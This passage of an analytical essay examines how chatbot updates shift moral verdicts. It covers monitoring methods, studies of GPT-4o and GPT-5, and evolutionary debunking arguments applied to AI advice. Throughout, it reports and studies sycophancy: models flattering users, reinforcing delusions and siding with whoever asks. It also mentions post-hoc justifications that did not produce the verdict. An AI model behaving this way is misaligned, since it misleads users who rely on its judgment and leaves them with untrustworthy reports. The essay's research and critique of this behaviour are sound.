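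Occasionally the pattern of changes suggests which component was altered. At one provider, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, so the company had probably altered the table that converts numbers into text and left the model unchanged. But the researchers acknowledge that log-probability tracking generally can't distinguish a new model from new server software.

These methods are also poorly suited to moral verdicts. They need control over settings that a chat app doesn't offer, so they monitor the API rather than the app where most people would ask about a wedding. They are sensitive enough to detect changes that affect no one's verdict, but they can still miss some that do. For example, a test that sends only the letter "x" would miss a new filter that intercepts questions about killing. Himmelreich suspected such a change when, within nine days, GPT-4o became less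 likely to answer the trolley question although the snapshot was the same.

It makes sense to use such an alarm to trigger a proper moral test. The test works only if the researcher already has answers from before the change, so the researcher has to put the same conflicts to the model every week or two, even when nothing appears to be happening.

### One name, two months apart

Some changes are large enough to see without special methods. In a study of long conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5, Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-5 through the API in early October 2025. They compared the results with tests that the benchmarking project SpiralBench had run in mid-August using the same model name and 14 opening messages. In August, harmful behaviour such as reinforcing delusions outweighed helpful behaviour such as pushing back by roughly ten to one, but by October the ratio had roughly reversed.

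A language model graded both sets for that comparison. When two research assistants graded the October conversations, helpful behaviour led by only 2.6 to 1. The direction is the same, but the size of the reversal evidently depends on the grader.

GPT-4o serves as a comparison, although the study doesn't present it as one. Its API scores were about the same in August and October, and they would probably have changed if the grader or the model simulating the user had changed between those dates. So it is fairly safe to conclude that OpenAI had changed GPT-5 or something around it.

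Kirgis and colleagues tested gpt-5-chat-latest, an alias that OpenAI says points to the GPT-5 snapshot currently used in ChatGPT, so OpenAI had never promised that the model behind it would stay the same. The reversal might also have been intentional. On 14 October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health. That would fit the new behaviour, but two tests two months apart can't show whether the reversal happened in one step or several, or whether new training, a new system prompt or a new filter caused it.

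The same study's comparison of interfaces has a similar gap. GPT-4o behaved worse through the API than in the chat product, but the size of the difference depended heavily on the kind of behaviour. Each score below is the average total per turn, with each instance weighted from 1 to 3 by its strength.

| Behaviour | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, chat | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
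| Escalating the story or its tone | 3.01 | 1.73 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Praise and flattery | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Referring the user to outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

Flattery, the behaviour closest to siding with the user, hardly differed between ChatGPT and the API, and the difference for GPT-4o was well within the margin of error. That is mildly reassuring for researchers who study sycophancy through the API. Referrals to outside help differed most, with GPT-4o making 40 times as many in ChatGPT. An extra instruction or safety layer in ChatGPT could easily explain this, but outsiders can't inspect those layers. The gap between the interfaces also shrank as conversations went on. By about the fifteenth turn, GPT-4o was reinforcing delusions and escalating about equally in both, so a test of short conversations would have exaggerated the gap.

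Kirgis and colleagues also found that GPT-5 behaved better than GPT-4o in the chat product. Because the improvement followed a public backlash and lawsuits, they take it as evidence that company policy influences such behaviour. The timing is consistent with this, but GPT-4o and GPT-5 are different models, and a company can release a better-behaved model for reasons unrelated to a lawsuit.

### A fixed identifier with changing behaviour

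OpenAI could point its alias to a different version of the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a fixed identifier, and Anthropic promises in its documentation not to update the weights or configuration behind it. However, Anthropic reserves the right to change the software that serves the model, such as routing, safety classifiers and the code that picks each token, and describes the effects as "minor differences".

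Huang put the same moral dilemmas to Sonnet 4.6 in June and August 2026, about seven weeks apart.

| Measure | June | August |
|---|---|---|
| Pull towards an answer's place in the list, reasoning off | −0.176 | −0.091 |
| Inconsistency when the question switches from "approve" to "oppose", reasoning off | −0.273 | −0.273 |
| Share of trials in which the model reasoned, at the low setting | 59% | 0% |

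One measure fell by roughly half while another stayed the same to three decimal places, so a researcher who had tracked only the second would have reported no change in the model. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because it was measured on just 11 matched groups of questions, although in two larger comparisons the drop was 41% and 48%.

A change in either of the first two measures can be mistaken for a change in moral stance. If the first measure works like Huang's other pulls, a model with no preference in a dilemma would have chosen the first-listed course about 41% of the time in June and 45% in August. Anyone who always listed the same course first would have recorded a small moral shift, even though the model still had no preference.

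The third row could matter more to users, because Kaplan found that switching off reasoning can expose shifts in behaviour that reasoning had hidden. Sonnet 4.6 also began refusing the two vet dilemmas in this period. Huang found no notice of any of these changes and does not identify the mechanism behind them.

Huang sent identical prompts to three other models days or weeks apart to judge what counts as stable. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5% of the time after four weeks, and Sonnet 4.5 did so 98.8% of the time after two. GPT-5.6 Luna did so 85.6% of the time over three to fourteen days, but its average stance barely changed. Random choice alone can explain Luna's figure. If a model gives its usual answer with probability q, two of its answers agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 85.6% therefore implies a q of about 92%. A user who asked such a model about the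 same close case twice would get contradictory verdicts about one time in seven, even without an update.

The software between the researcher and the model can also change. Huang reached Sonnet 4.6 through a command-line program that adds its own text to each request, and checked that only dates and version numbers in this text had changed over the summer. The check was worth making because, by default, the Claude program adds a 17,766-character system prompt about software engineering to a question, and a later release changed how the program numbers messages.

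### Successive releases without a stated cause

Researchers who compare named releases know that the model changed and when the new version came out, but not which part of the development process changed the verdicts. According to Kaplan, Naser (2026) traced changes in moral values across released editions of 14 models. Two editions can differ in their training text, post-training and size, so researchers can use such a comparison to date a shift in values but not to attribute it to a guideline or a reward signal.

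Public weights don't solve this problem. *The Moving Target* tested three successive generations of each of four open model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on five benchmarks related to trustworthiness, using three prompt templates per benchmark, for 180 evaluations in all. Scores changed between successive generations by much more than chance would explain, and the paper recommends testing each later version again instead of relying on an earlier score. Anyone can download these models and confirm the result. But weights are only the product of training, and comparing two sets of them does not reveal what the developers were trying to achieve.

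*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) examines verdicts closer to the one about the wedding. Kirgis asked 21 models from six companies to rate how wrong the behaviour was in 116 short scenes, from 0 to 4, and compared their ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans. Models from the same company tended to give similar ratings. At almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the human ratings, treating disloyalty and disobedience more leniently and harm and unfairness more severely. OpenAI's models were especially lenient about disloyalty. They might therefore be lenient towards a guest who skips a friend's wedding, although the study's example of disloyalty is an employee who jokes with competitors about his company's bad year.

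Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for directly. This is a reasonable guess, but Kirgis acknowledges that the study can't establish whether the cause lies in the early or later stages of training. Post-training could explain why models from one company resemble each other, but so could the text they learned from, since Christian and colleagues traced differences in reward models' values back to their base models.

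### Which changes become public cases

The Gemini, GPT-4o and Grok episodes became public because people noticed the output, found it outrageous or funny, and shared it until the companies responded. A change that made a chatbot side with its users in 65% of conflicts instead of 60% would produce no single output striking enough to share. Even serious faults can go unrecognised. Chauvin and colleagues note that bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure went undetected for weeks in 2025, although they degraded 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak.

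This kind of selection can distort conclusions about causes. Edits to system prompts can have sudden and bizarre effects, such as Grok's references to South Africa, which are easier to spot than a gradual increase in leniency. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 changes shift moral verdicts in a year, 20 through prompt edits and 80 through training. If the public notices half of the shifts from prompt edits but only 5% of those from training, the public cases will be 10 prompt edits and 4 training changes. Anyone who generalised from those cases would attribute 71% of shifts to prompts, when the true share was 20%.

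Rollbacks are also a biased sample of updates. Developers withdraw updates that embarrass them and keep ones that users like, so they rarely reverse a change that is both popular and good for business. Companies also choose which episodes to explain, and explaining is more attractive when the cause is an innocent mistake. The famous cases are therefore good evidence that a prompt or a training signal can change what a model says, but they don't reliably indicate how often each one does.

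### Matching dates to policies

An outsider who has dated a change can't assume that a guideline published the same week caused the change, because a company may train a model on a new rule months before or after publishing it. OpenAI revised its Model Spec and updated GPT-6 Luna on the same day in October 2026, but its models did not yet fully reflect the revised text. The shared date could easily make Luna's new tone look like a result of the revision.

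Coincidences of this kind are more likely than they seem. If a company makes five policy announcements a year and an outsider accepts any match within two weeks on either side, the five windows cover 140 days. At the average rate from the 2025 monitoring, 0.86 detected changes per endpoint per year, there is about a 28% chance that at least one change falls inside a window, even if the changes have nothing to do with the announcements. A match is more convincing if the announcement gave reason to expect a particular shift and the relevant verdicts moved in that direction while others did not change.

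### What developers disclose, and what they could

AI companies disclose changes inconsistently. Together AI logs its model swaps, xAI copies its prompts to a public site by hand, and Anthropic keeps its model identifiers fixed but may change the software around them without notice. In mid-2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies about suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius replied that they could not share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

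Developers can have legitimate reasons for withholding details. A precise description of a new safety filter helps people get around it, and a training recipe is valuable to competitors. A company that adjusts its servers every week may also think most adjustments are too minor to report. Sometimes the developer doesn't know what to disclose. OpenAI said it could not yet describe how responses differed after a 2024 update to GPT-4o. None of these reasons prevents a company from publishing the date of a change and the layer it affected.

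Legal duties, as first enacted, don't go that far either. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date, but they only have to give it to regulators on request and, in part, to businesses that build on the model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or substantially modify one. That law mainly concerns catastrophic risks, so a developer could comply without disclosing that its chatbot now judges people less harshly for missing a wedding.

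A complete change log would list new models and any changes to filters, routing and default reasoning, since Huang's results show that fixed weights don't guarantee fixed behaviour. Outsiders could check the log with the monitoring methods. If they detected a lasting change with no matching entry, they would know the log was incomplete.

Dated snapshots would let researchers measure how each logged change affected moral verdicts, if developers also kept the versions they withdrew. Outsiders have no snapshot of the flattering version of GPT-4o. If a withdrawn version is too harmful for general use, a developer could still give approved researchers access to it.

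Finding the responsible component requires versions that only the developer can build. The cheapest useful set leaves out one component at a time. Suppose an update consists of a new reward signal, new example answers and a new system prompt, and the developer publishes these invented scores:

| Version | Share of conflicts in which the model sides with the user |
|---|---|
| Before the update | 60% |
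| Full update | 78% |
| Update without the new reward signal | 64% |
| Update without the new example answers | 70% |
| Update without the new system prompt | 78% |

Leaving out the reward signal removes 14 points of the 18-point rise, and leaving out the examples removes 8. These add up to 22, more than the whole rise, so the effects of the signal and the examples must partly depend on each other. Leaving out the prompt makes no difference. Leaving out one component at a time takes five versions instead of the eight needed to measure every combination, and with six components it would take eight instead of 64. OpenAI may already have some of the needed models, because it tests adjustments separately before combining them into an update.

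Even complete scores would not show why the developer made the change. To learn that, outsiders would need a record, written before the release, of what the developer wanted the update to do and how it expected the update to affect users' personal conflicts.

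## Whether tracing a verdict to company policy discredits it

If a developer published the scores, the versions with one component left out, and a memo written before the release, the wedding guest could learn that the chatbot had cleared them because the company had begun to reward answers that users liked. Many people would then stop trusting the verdict. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether such a discovery should undermine trust, though they have mostly considered evolution rather than a company as the cause.

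In a debunking argument, someone argues that a judgment is unjustified because its cause has nothing to do with whether it is true. Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, lists versions about colour, free will, mathematics, religion and many other subjects. All of them go from a claim about what does or doesn't explain a mental state to a negative assessment of its epistemic standing.

The best-known moral version is Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Street argues that natural selection strongly influenced what people value by favouring whatever helped their ancestors to survive and reproduce. If moral truths are independent of what anyone values, selection would have led people to them only by chance. A defender of independent truths could reply that grasping them helped our ancestors to survive. Street answers that a simpler explanation works better.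 Valuing their children led people to protect them, which helped the family line whether or not the value judgment was true.

Richard Joyce argues along similar lines in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), using a thought experiment recounted in a blog post, *On a Certain Kind of Philosophical Error* (2009). One pill makes people believe that Napoleon lost at Waterloo, and another makes them believe that he won. Joyce thinks that people who discover they have taken the first pill should start to doubt that Napoleon lost. The discovery takes away their reason for the belief but doesn't show that it is false, since Napoleon did lose.

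Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, reduces such arguments to a causal premise and an epistemic one. Adapted to a chatbot, with the step to the conclusion spelled out, the argument runs:

1. The model gives verdict V because of factor F.
2. F does not track whether V is true.
3. A judgment explained by a factor that does not track its truth is unjustified, unless it has independent support.
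4. So, without independent support, the fact that the model gives V is no reason to believe V.

Roughly, F tracks the truth if the verdicts it produces would tend to be different if the truth were different.

### Taking a chatbot's word for it

Street and Joyce are concerned with people's own moral beliefs. The wedding guest has a different problem, which is whether to take a chatbot's word. The last step of the argument needs some repair for this case, because a source can lack justified beliefs and still be informative. A thermometer has no beliefs at all. What the guest needs to know is how much likelier the verdict is if it is true than if it is false:

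P(model gives V | V is true) / P(model gives V | V is false)

A verdict with a likelihood ratio of 3 triples the odds that V is true, and one with a ratio of 1 leaves those odds unchanged. Asking what the ratio is does not require settling whether the model believes anything.

The guest also loses less from debunking than Street's readers do. People who learn that evolution gave them all their values can only test some of their value judgments against others, which Street compares to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools. A guest who learns that the chatbot clears nearly everyone can still rely on their own judgment, their memory of what they promised, and friends who know both people, as they could before they asked.

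Some philosophers doubt that anyone should accept moral verdicts on trust, even from a reliable source. If they are right, a chatbot is mainly useful for pointing out moral considerations, and a user loses little when its verdict alone turns out to be worthless.

### How much of a verdict an update explains

Kahane sets a demanding standard for the first premise. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics or arrived at relativity, but that is no reason to doubt relativity. The full causal history of any belief includes factors that have nothing to do with truth. Such a factor debunks a belief only if it rules out any influence that does track the truth.

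An update seldom meets this standard. Comparing verdicts before and after an update measures only what the update changed, and many other things also produce the verdict. For example, suppose an update makes a model side with users in 78% of conflicts instead of 60%. Assume that users are in the right in half of all conflicts, and that the old model sided with 90% of those users and 30% of the users who were in the wrong. The update then changes 45% of the old model's "you were wrong" verdicts to "you were right", regardless of the facts.

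| | Old model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|
| Clears users who were in the right | 90% | 94.5% |
| Clears users who were in the wrong | 30% | 61.5% |
| Chance that a user it clears was in the right | 75% | 61% |
| Chance that a user it blames was in the wrong | 87.5% | 87.5% |

The updated model clears the user in 78 of every 100 conflicts, including 60 in which the old model would have done the same. When the model clears a user, that is now weaker evidence that the user was in the right, though it is still evidence. A verdict against the user is as informative as before, because the update only changed verdicts from blaming the user to clearing them. So someone who learns that a company's training made its model more flattering should discount the model's reassurance but not its criticism.

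Of the real cases, the edit that made Grok talk about South Africa comes closest to fully explaining a model's response. An instruction to give one particular response produces it regardless of the evidence, much as Joyce's pill does. Most updates don't work this way, and a user can partly test for the difference by changing the facts. The guest could tell the chatbot in one conversation that the friend had urged people not to travel, and in another that the guest had promised to give a speech. If the verdict changes, something in the model is responding to morally relevant facts. If the chatbot clears the guest every time, a tendency to please users may fully explain the verdict.

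This premise is easier to support for debunkers of chatbots than for debunkers of human morality, because a researcher can rerun a system prompt in an afternoon. Nobody can rerun human evolution to check how morality evolved, and *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* casts doubt on both Street's and Joyce's accounts of it.

### Policies chosen for moral reasons

The second premise is much less secure when F is a company's policy. Natural selection involves no thought about what is right, whereas the people who write a policy may have thought hard about it. OpenAI decided that ChatGPT should help users think through a break-up instead of telling them what to do. If that was a good moral decision, moral reasons reach the model through the policy. Hospitals teach nurses to ask patients for consent, and nobody dismisses a nurse's opinion about consent because it came from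 hospital policy.

*You just believe that because* (White 2010) starts with an everyday case. Someone who believes that Tom's new baby is a boy might explain this by saying that they remember the name, Owen. The memory is both part of the cause of the belief and the person's grounds for it. "The model says so because of its training" can work in the same way. If the training taught the model to consider what the absent friend had been counting on, then describing the cause also describes a reason.

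Vavova (2014), in *Evolutionary Debunking of Moral Realism*, argues more generally that debunkers must provide evidence of error. Showing only that some factor influenced a judgment somehow is "no challenge at all". An optometrist who reports that you seem to be blue-green colour-blind has given you evidence of error, and you can't answer by pointing at a wall and insisting that it is green. A sceptic who points out that your senses might be deceiving you has done no tests, and most people carry on as before.

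Such evidence exists for user approval, since Cheng and colleagues found that people rated flattering answers more highly. A company could still defend user approval with what philosophers call a third-factor account. Vavova describes one by David Enoch, who argues that evolution selected for survival and that survival is by and large good, so the values evolution gave us roughly match the moral truth even though evolution didn't select for truth. A company might likewise argue that it wants people to return, that people return to advice that helps them, and that its model therefore learns to give good advice. Vavova finds Enoch's starting assumption hard to defend because it is the kind of belief the debunker has called into question. The company's assumption, however, can be tested empirically. Cheng and colleagues' participants were more willing to return to the version that took their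 side, so the link between return visits and good advice probably breaks down when good advice conflicts with flattery.

A company's motives, whether good, bad or mixed, don't determine whether its model gets things right. Google had a defensible reason for varying the people in Gemini's pictures, but some of the historical pictures were still inaccurate. A company that fears lawsuits may train its model to be careful with people in distress, and the model's answers to them may improve.

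A critic can accept all of this and still have a serious objection. Even if every candidate version of a model comes from people thinking carefully about ethics, a company that releases the version trial users return to most is selecting for something other than truth. This doesn't require a bad motive, since evolution had no motives at all. The company also can't always rely on its own methods to remove the distortion. When a copy of the model grades the model's answers against written guidelines, the copy may share the fault it is supposed to catch. Street's point about contaminated tools applies here with some force, though people outside the company can still notice what the grader misses.

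OpenAI's release of the flattering version of GPT-4o and its later withdrawal were both company decisions, and the withdrawal probably made the model's verdicts more reliable. Someone who rejects every verdict that depends on a company decision has to reject those of the corrected model as well as those of the flattering one.

### The genetic fallacy and its limits

People who dismiss a claim because of its origin risk committing the genetic fallacy, which is to confuse the causes of a belief with the reasons for it. Kahane's example is a medical hypothesis that Karl Marx's theory of alienation came from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if the hypothesis is correct, it is no objection to the theory, and a critic still has to find fault with the reasons Marx gave.

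Kahane also explains when the charge of fallacy does not apply. A belief chosen by tossing a coin is unjustified, and pointing this out is not a fallacy. The origin of a belief matters most when its holder can give no reason for it except that it seems right, because then there is nothing else to examine.

Whether the charge succeeds for a chatbot therefore depends on what the reply contains. If it contains only "you did nothing wrong", the guest can judge it only by its source. If it adds that the guest had warned the friend in March about the cost of the trip, the guest can check this and judge how much it matters. LessWrong's *Screening off* explains that experts' belief in a claim is evidence for it, but usually adds nothing once you know the arguments that persuaded them. By the same logic, learning that a company's policy prompted the model to produce an argument adds nothing if you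 can assess the argument yourself.

However, a model's reply can mislead by leaving out relevant arguments, even if every sentence in it is true. A flattering reply might mention the expense and the exhaustion, both real, and omit the speech that the guest had promised to give. If the guest knows that the company rewarded agreeable answers, they can infer what sort of consideration is likely to be missing, and they can easily look for it by asking the chatbot to argue the friend's side.

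The reasons in a reply may also have played no part in producing the verdict. Turri's *Believing For a Reason* describes a juror who has followed a trial closely and has excellent reasons to think the defendant guilty, but ignores them and decides by tossing a coin. A model could likewise settle on clearing the guest and then write a sound justification. The guest could still use that justification, but it would be a mistake to expect the same good sense from the model in the next conflict, or to trust this juror in the next trial.

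Kahane also stresses that debunking a verdict can only remove support for it, not provide support for the opposite verdict. If a guest finds out that the chatbot that told them "you did nothing wrong" flatters everyone, they lose a reason to believe it, but the discovery doesn't show that they did something wrong or owe an apology.

### Approval, complaints and objections

"Company policy" covers very different causes. A useful test for any cause of a verdict is whether it would have led to the same verdict if the facts had been reversed. Kahane mentions a doting mother who admires whatever her son does, and who would have admired the opposite just as much.

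Training on user approval would often have produced the same verdict even if it were false. People who ask whether they behaved badly usually prefer to hear that they didn't, whether or not they did. If thumbs-up clicks produced a verdict about the person asking, that is a strong reason to distrust it. The clicks may do less harm when the user has no stake in the answer, as when someone asks whether a Roman emperor was cruel, because a thumbs-up may then reflect how good the answer was.

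An owner's complaints are harder to assess. Elon Musk objected to particular answers from Grok, and xAI changed its instructions. Musk may have been right about some of those answers. But if the owner's displeasure is enough to change an answer, an owner with the opposite opinions would have changed it the opposite way. Even if Grok's new answer were correct, it would be correct by luck, and users would have no good reason to trust it. The exception is an owner who is a good judge of the matter. Grok's answer would then be a form of testimony from the owner, and users would need to ask how reliable the owner is.

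A third sort of change begins with a reasoned objection. In an invented example, a user tells a developer that its chatbot accepts the guest's exhaustion as an excuse but calls the friend's silence cruel, although the friend may be exhausted too. The developer checks other conversations, finds the same double standard, and trains the model to apply one standard to both people. This change depended on a real inconsistency. If the objection had been mistaken, the check would probably have shown it, and the developer would have left the verdict as it was.

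A company can still resemble Turri's juror. It may have an excellent objection on file but act only because the complaint went viral. A single change can't show whether the company responds to reasons or to publicity, but a record of its decisions could show whether it also accepts sound objections that got little attention and rejects popular ones that are unsound. If it does neither, its changes depend on publicity, even when they happen to be improvements.

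### Checking a cause when the truth is in dispute

All these judgments seem to require knowing the moral truth already. Vavova makes this point against Street. People think that evolution may have distorted their moral beliefs only because they think that morality is about more than reproduction. Someone who assumed nothing about morality would have no idea whether selection had pushed them towards the truth or away from it. Likewise, critics of a chatbot can't call a company's influence distorting without some moral assumptions, so the sensible course is to look for assumptions that both sides of a dispute share.

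The weakest useful assumption may be that who was at fault doesn't depend on who is asking. Given only this, if a model tells the guest that only the friend was wrong, and tells the friend that only the guest was wrong, at least one of the two verdicts is false, and we don't have to decide which. If this happens in 40% of conflicts, at least 20% of the model's verdicts across all the conflicts are false.

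Settled cases provide another check. Vavova notes that a colour-blind person could test their vision against labelled colour cards. The moral equivalent would be cases on which people agree despite disagreeing about much else, such as someone lying to a friend to get their savings. If an update makes a model excuse the liar, the update is a distorting influence by almost anyone's standards. Passing the test is weaker evidence, since an update could skew the hard verdicts and leave the easy ones alone. People's agreement on the easy cases also has causes, which could themselves be distorting.

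The votes on r/AmITheAsshole are only a rough standard of moral truth. They are better for detecting flattery, because the voters have no stake in the conflict. Their mistakes should have little to do with the poster's wish for a favorable verdict.

These checks also apply to the moral views of the people who use them. Kahane gives the example of the philosopher Peter Singer, who attributes common views on abortion and euthanasia to two thousand years of Christianity, although Friedrich Nietzsche would have attributed Singer's own utilitarianism to the same source. Someone who dismisses a chatbot's verdict because engineers in California wrote its guidelines also has moral opinions that come from a particular place and time. In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova discusses accusations of the form "you just believe that because you are a liberal, a Christian, an American", and argues that evidence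 of such influence sometimes undermines a belief, but not always.

Many cases fall between the clear ones: a suspicious cause doesn't justify giving up a belief but is still worrying. Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls these "gray cases" and argues that the worry gives a person reason to investigate. Most users who hear that their chatbot's maker rewards popular answers are probably in this position. They needn't reject the verdict, but they have reason to ask again from the other person's side.

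### Verdicts that survive every update

If ten successive models all clear the guest, no single update can be responsible for the verdict. Their agreement is a good answer to someone who says the model clears the guest only because of this spring's new reward signal, but it is much weaker evidence than it seems that the guest behaved well.

Say each version, taken alone, reaches the right verdict 75% of the time. Ten independent witnesses of this quality who all agreed would raise the odds by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. But successive versions may share their training text, their guidelines and the people who rated their answers. Allow just a 10% chance that one shared cause gave all ten the same verdict, so that together they are worth a single witness. The factor becomes

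(0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.75¹⁰) / (0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25¹⁰) ≈ 5

Even a slight suspicion that the versions agree because of a common cause removes nearly all the value of their agreement as evidence, and adding more versions from the same company would not restore it. Models from other companies would help only if they were independent, but they are often trained on much the same text, and some are trained on each other's answers.

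The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Kahane quotes, made the same point about human attitudes. Nearly everyone would rather have their pain in the past than in the future. Parfit argued that the fact that nearly everyone has this preference is no evidence that it is justified, because evolution would have given it to us even if it were unjustified.

A verdict's survival through updates can even be a warning sign. Developers tend to keep the updates that users like, so a verdict may last only because it is agreeable, and one that has lasted through ten updates may be very good at pleasing people.

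### Whether the restored version is neutral

The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored after a public outcry over an update was the product of earlier updates, and it probably flattered users too. It was therefore not the model's natural state, though a restored version can look like one. The protest was also a cause of the restored model's verdicts, and it needs the same scrutiny as any other cause, because protests tend to correct glaring faults and leave mild ones in place.

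However, some protests deserve more trust than others. The users who mocked GPT-4o were objecting to praise for themselves. That is some evidence that they weren't simply asking for the verdicts they preferred, just as an admission against one's own interest is more credible than a boast. A campaign to make a chatbot kinder to the campaigners' own side would not have this advantage.

Every other candidate for a neutral baseline also has causes. A base model reflects the text it learned from, a version without a system prompt reflects its post-training, and a refusal to take sides may reflect a company's caution.

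If "neutral" means "free of any company's influence", no version is neutral. The word is more useful in a narrower sense, for a model that applies the same standards whoever is asking and whoever is being judged. Researchers can test for that by swapping the narrator or the names. A model could pass this test with bad standards, as long as it applied them evenly.

### What counts as moral truth

The argument depends on whether F tracks moral truth, so its force may depend on what moral truth is. A realist, in Street's sense, holds that at least some moral truths are independent of everyone's attitudes. All the difficulties about tracking apply if realism is true. The guest either wronged the friend or didn't, and a reward for pleasing users has no obvious connection to which of these is true.

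A constructivist thinks that moral truth depends on people's attitudes once they have thought them through. In the version Street uses as an example, a person has a reason to do something if their judgment that they have that reason would survive once all their value judgments had been tested against each other. The evolutionary argument fails against this view because moral truth depends on the attitudes that evolution supplied, so there is no independent truth that they could fail to match. Kahane therefore holds that evolutionary debunking works only against people who believe in objective moral truths.

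A chatbot's defenders cannot use that reply, because evolution helped shape the guest's values and OpenAI's reward signal did not. For a constructivist, the answer about the wedding depends on what the guest would think after honest reflection, and a model that rewards the guest's first impulse can easily get it wrong. Street points out that constructivism allows for people to be wrong about values. Someone who thinks that outsiders deserve worse treatment is mistaken if that opinion would not survive scrutiny alongside their other values. A flattering chatbot would confirm the opinion without scrutinizing it.

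But constructivism weakens one of the tests. If the guest and the friend would reach different conclusions even after full reflection, then on some versions of the view a model could tell each of them something different and be right both times. Critics would then need to show that the model was following each person's first reaction instead of their considered values. Also, if people consult chatbots for years and come to share the chatbots' values, they will reflect using those values, as they already do with values from evolution. A constructivist might then have to accept verdicts that originated in a company's reward signal.

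Expressivists think moral statements primarily express attitudes rather than describe facts. Saying "you were wrong to stay away" expresses disapproval. Street discusses the expressivists Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard only in passing and sets their position aside. If a chatbot has no attitudes, its verdict expresses none of its own, and the guest has to decide whether to share the attitude its words would express if a person had written them. The origin of the verdict can still count against it. Most people disapprove of judges who side with whoever flatters or pays them, and an expressivist can disapprove of a model's training for similar reasons. This moral criticism of how the verdict came about doesn't require a theory of independent moral facts.

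Sinclair, in *Belief pills and the possibility of moral epistemology*, argues that evolutionary debunking is ineffective against a range of plausible positions about moral truth. That may well be right for human morality as a whole. The guest's question is narrower because it concerns one source among several, and the guest can still judge that source by their own values. A realist, a constructivist and an expressivist would explain differently what is wrong with a chatbot that tells everyone who asks that they are blameless, but each could advise the guest to get a second opinion.
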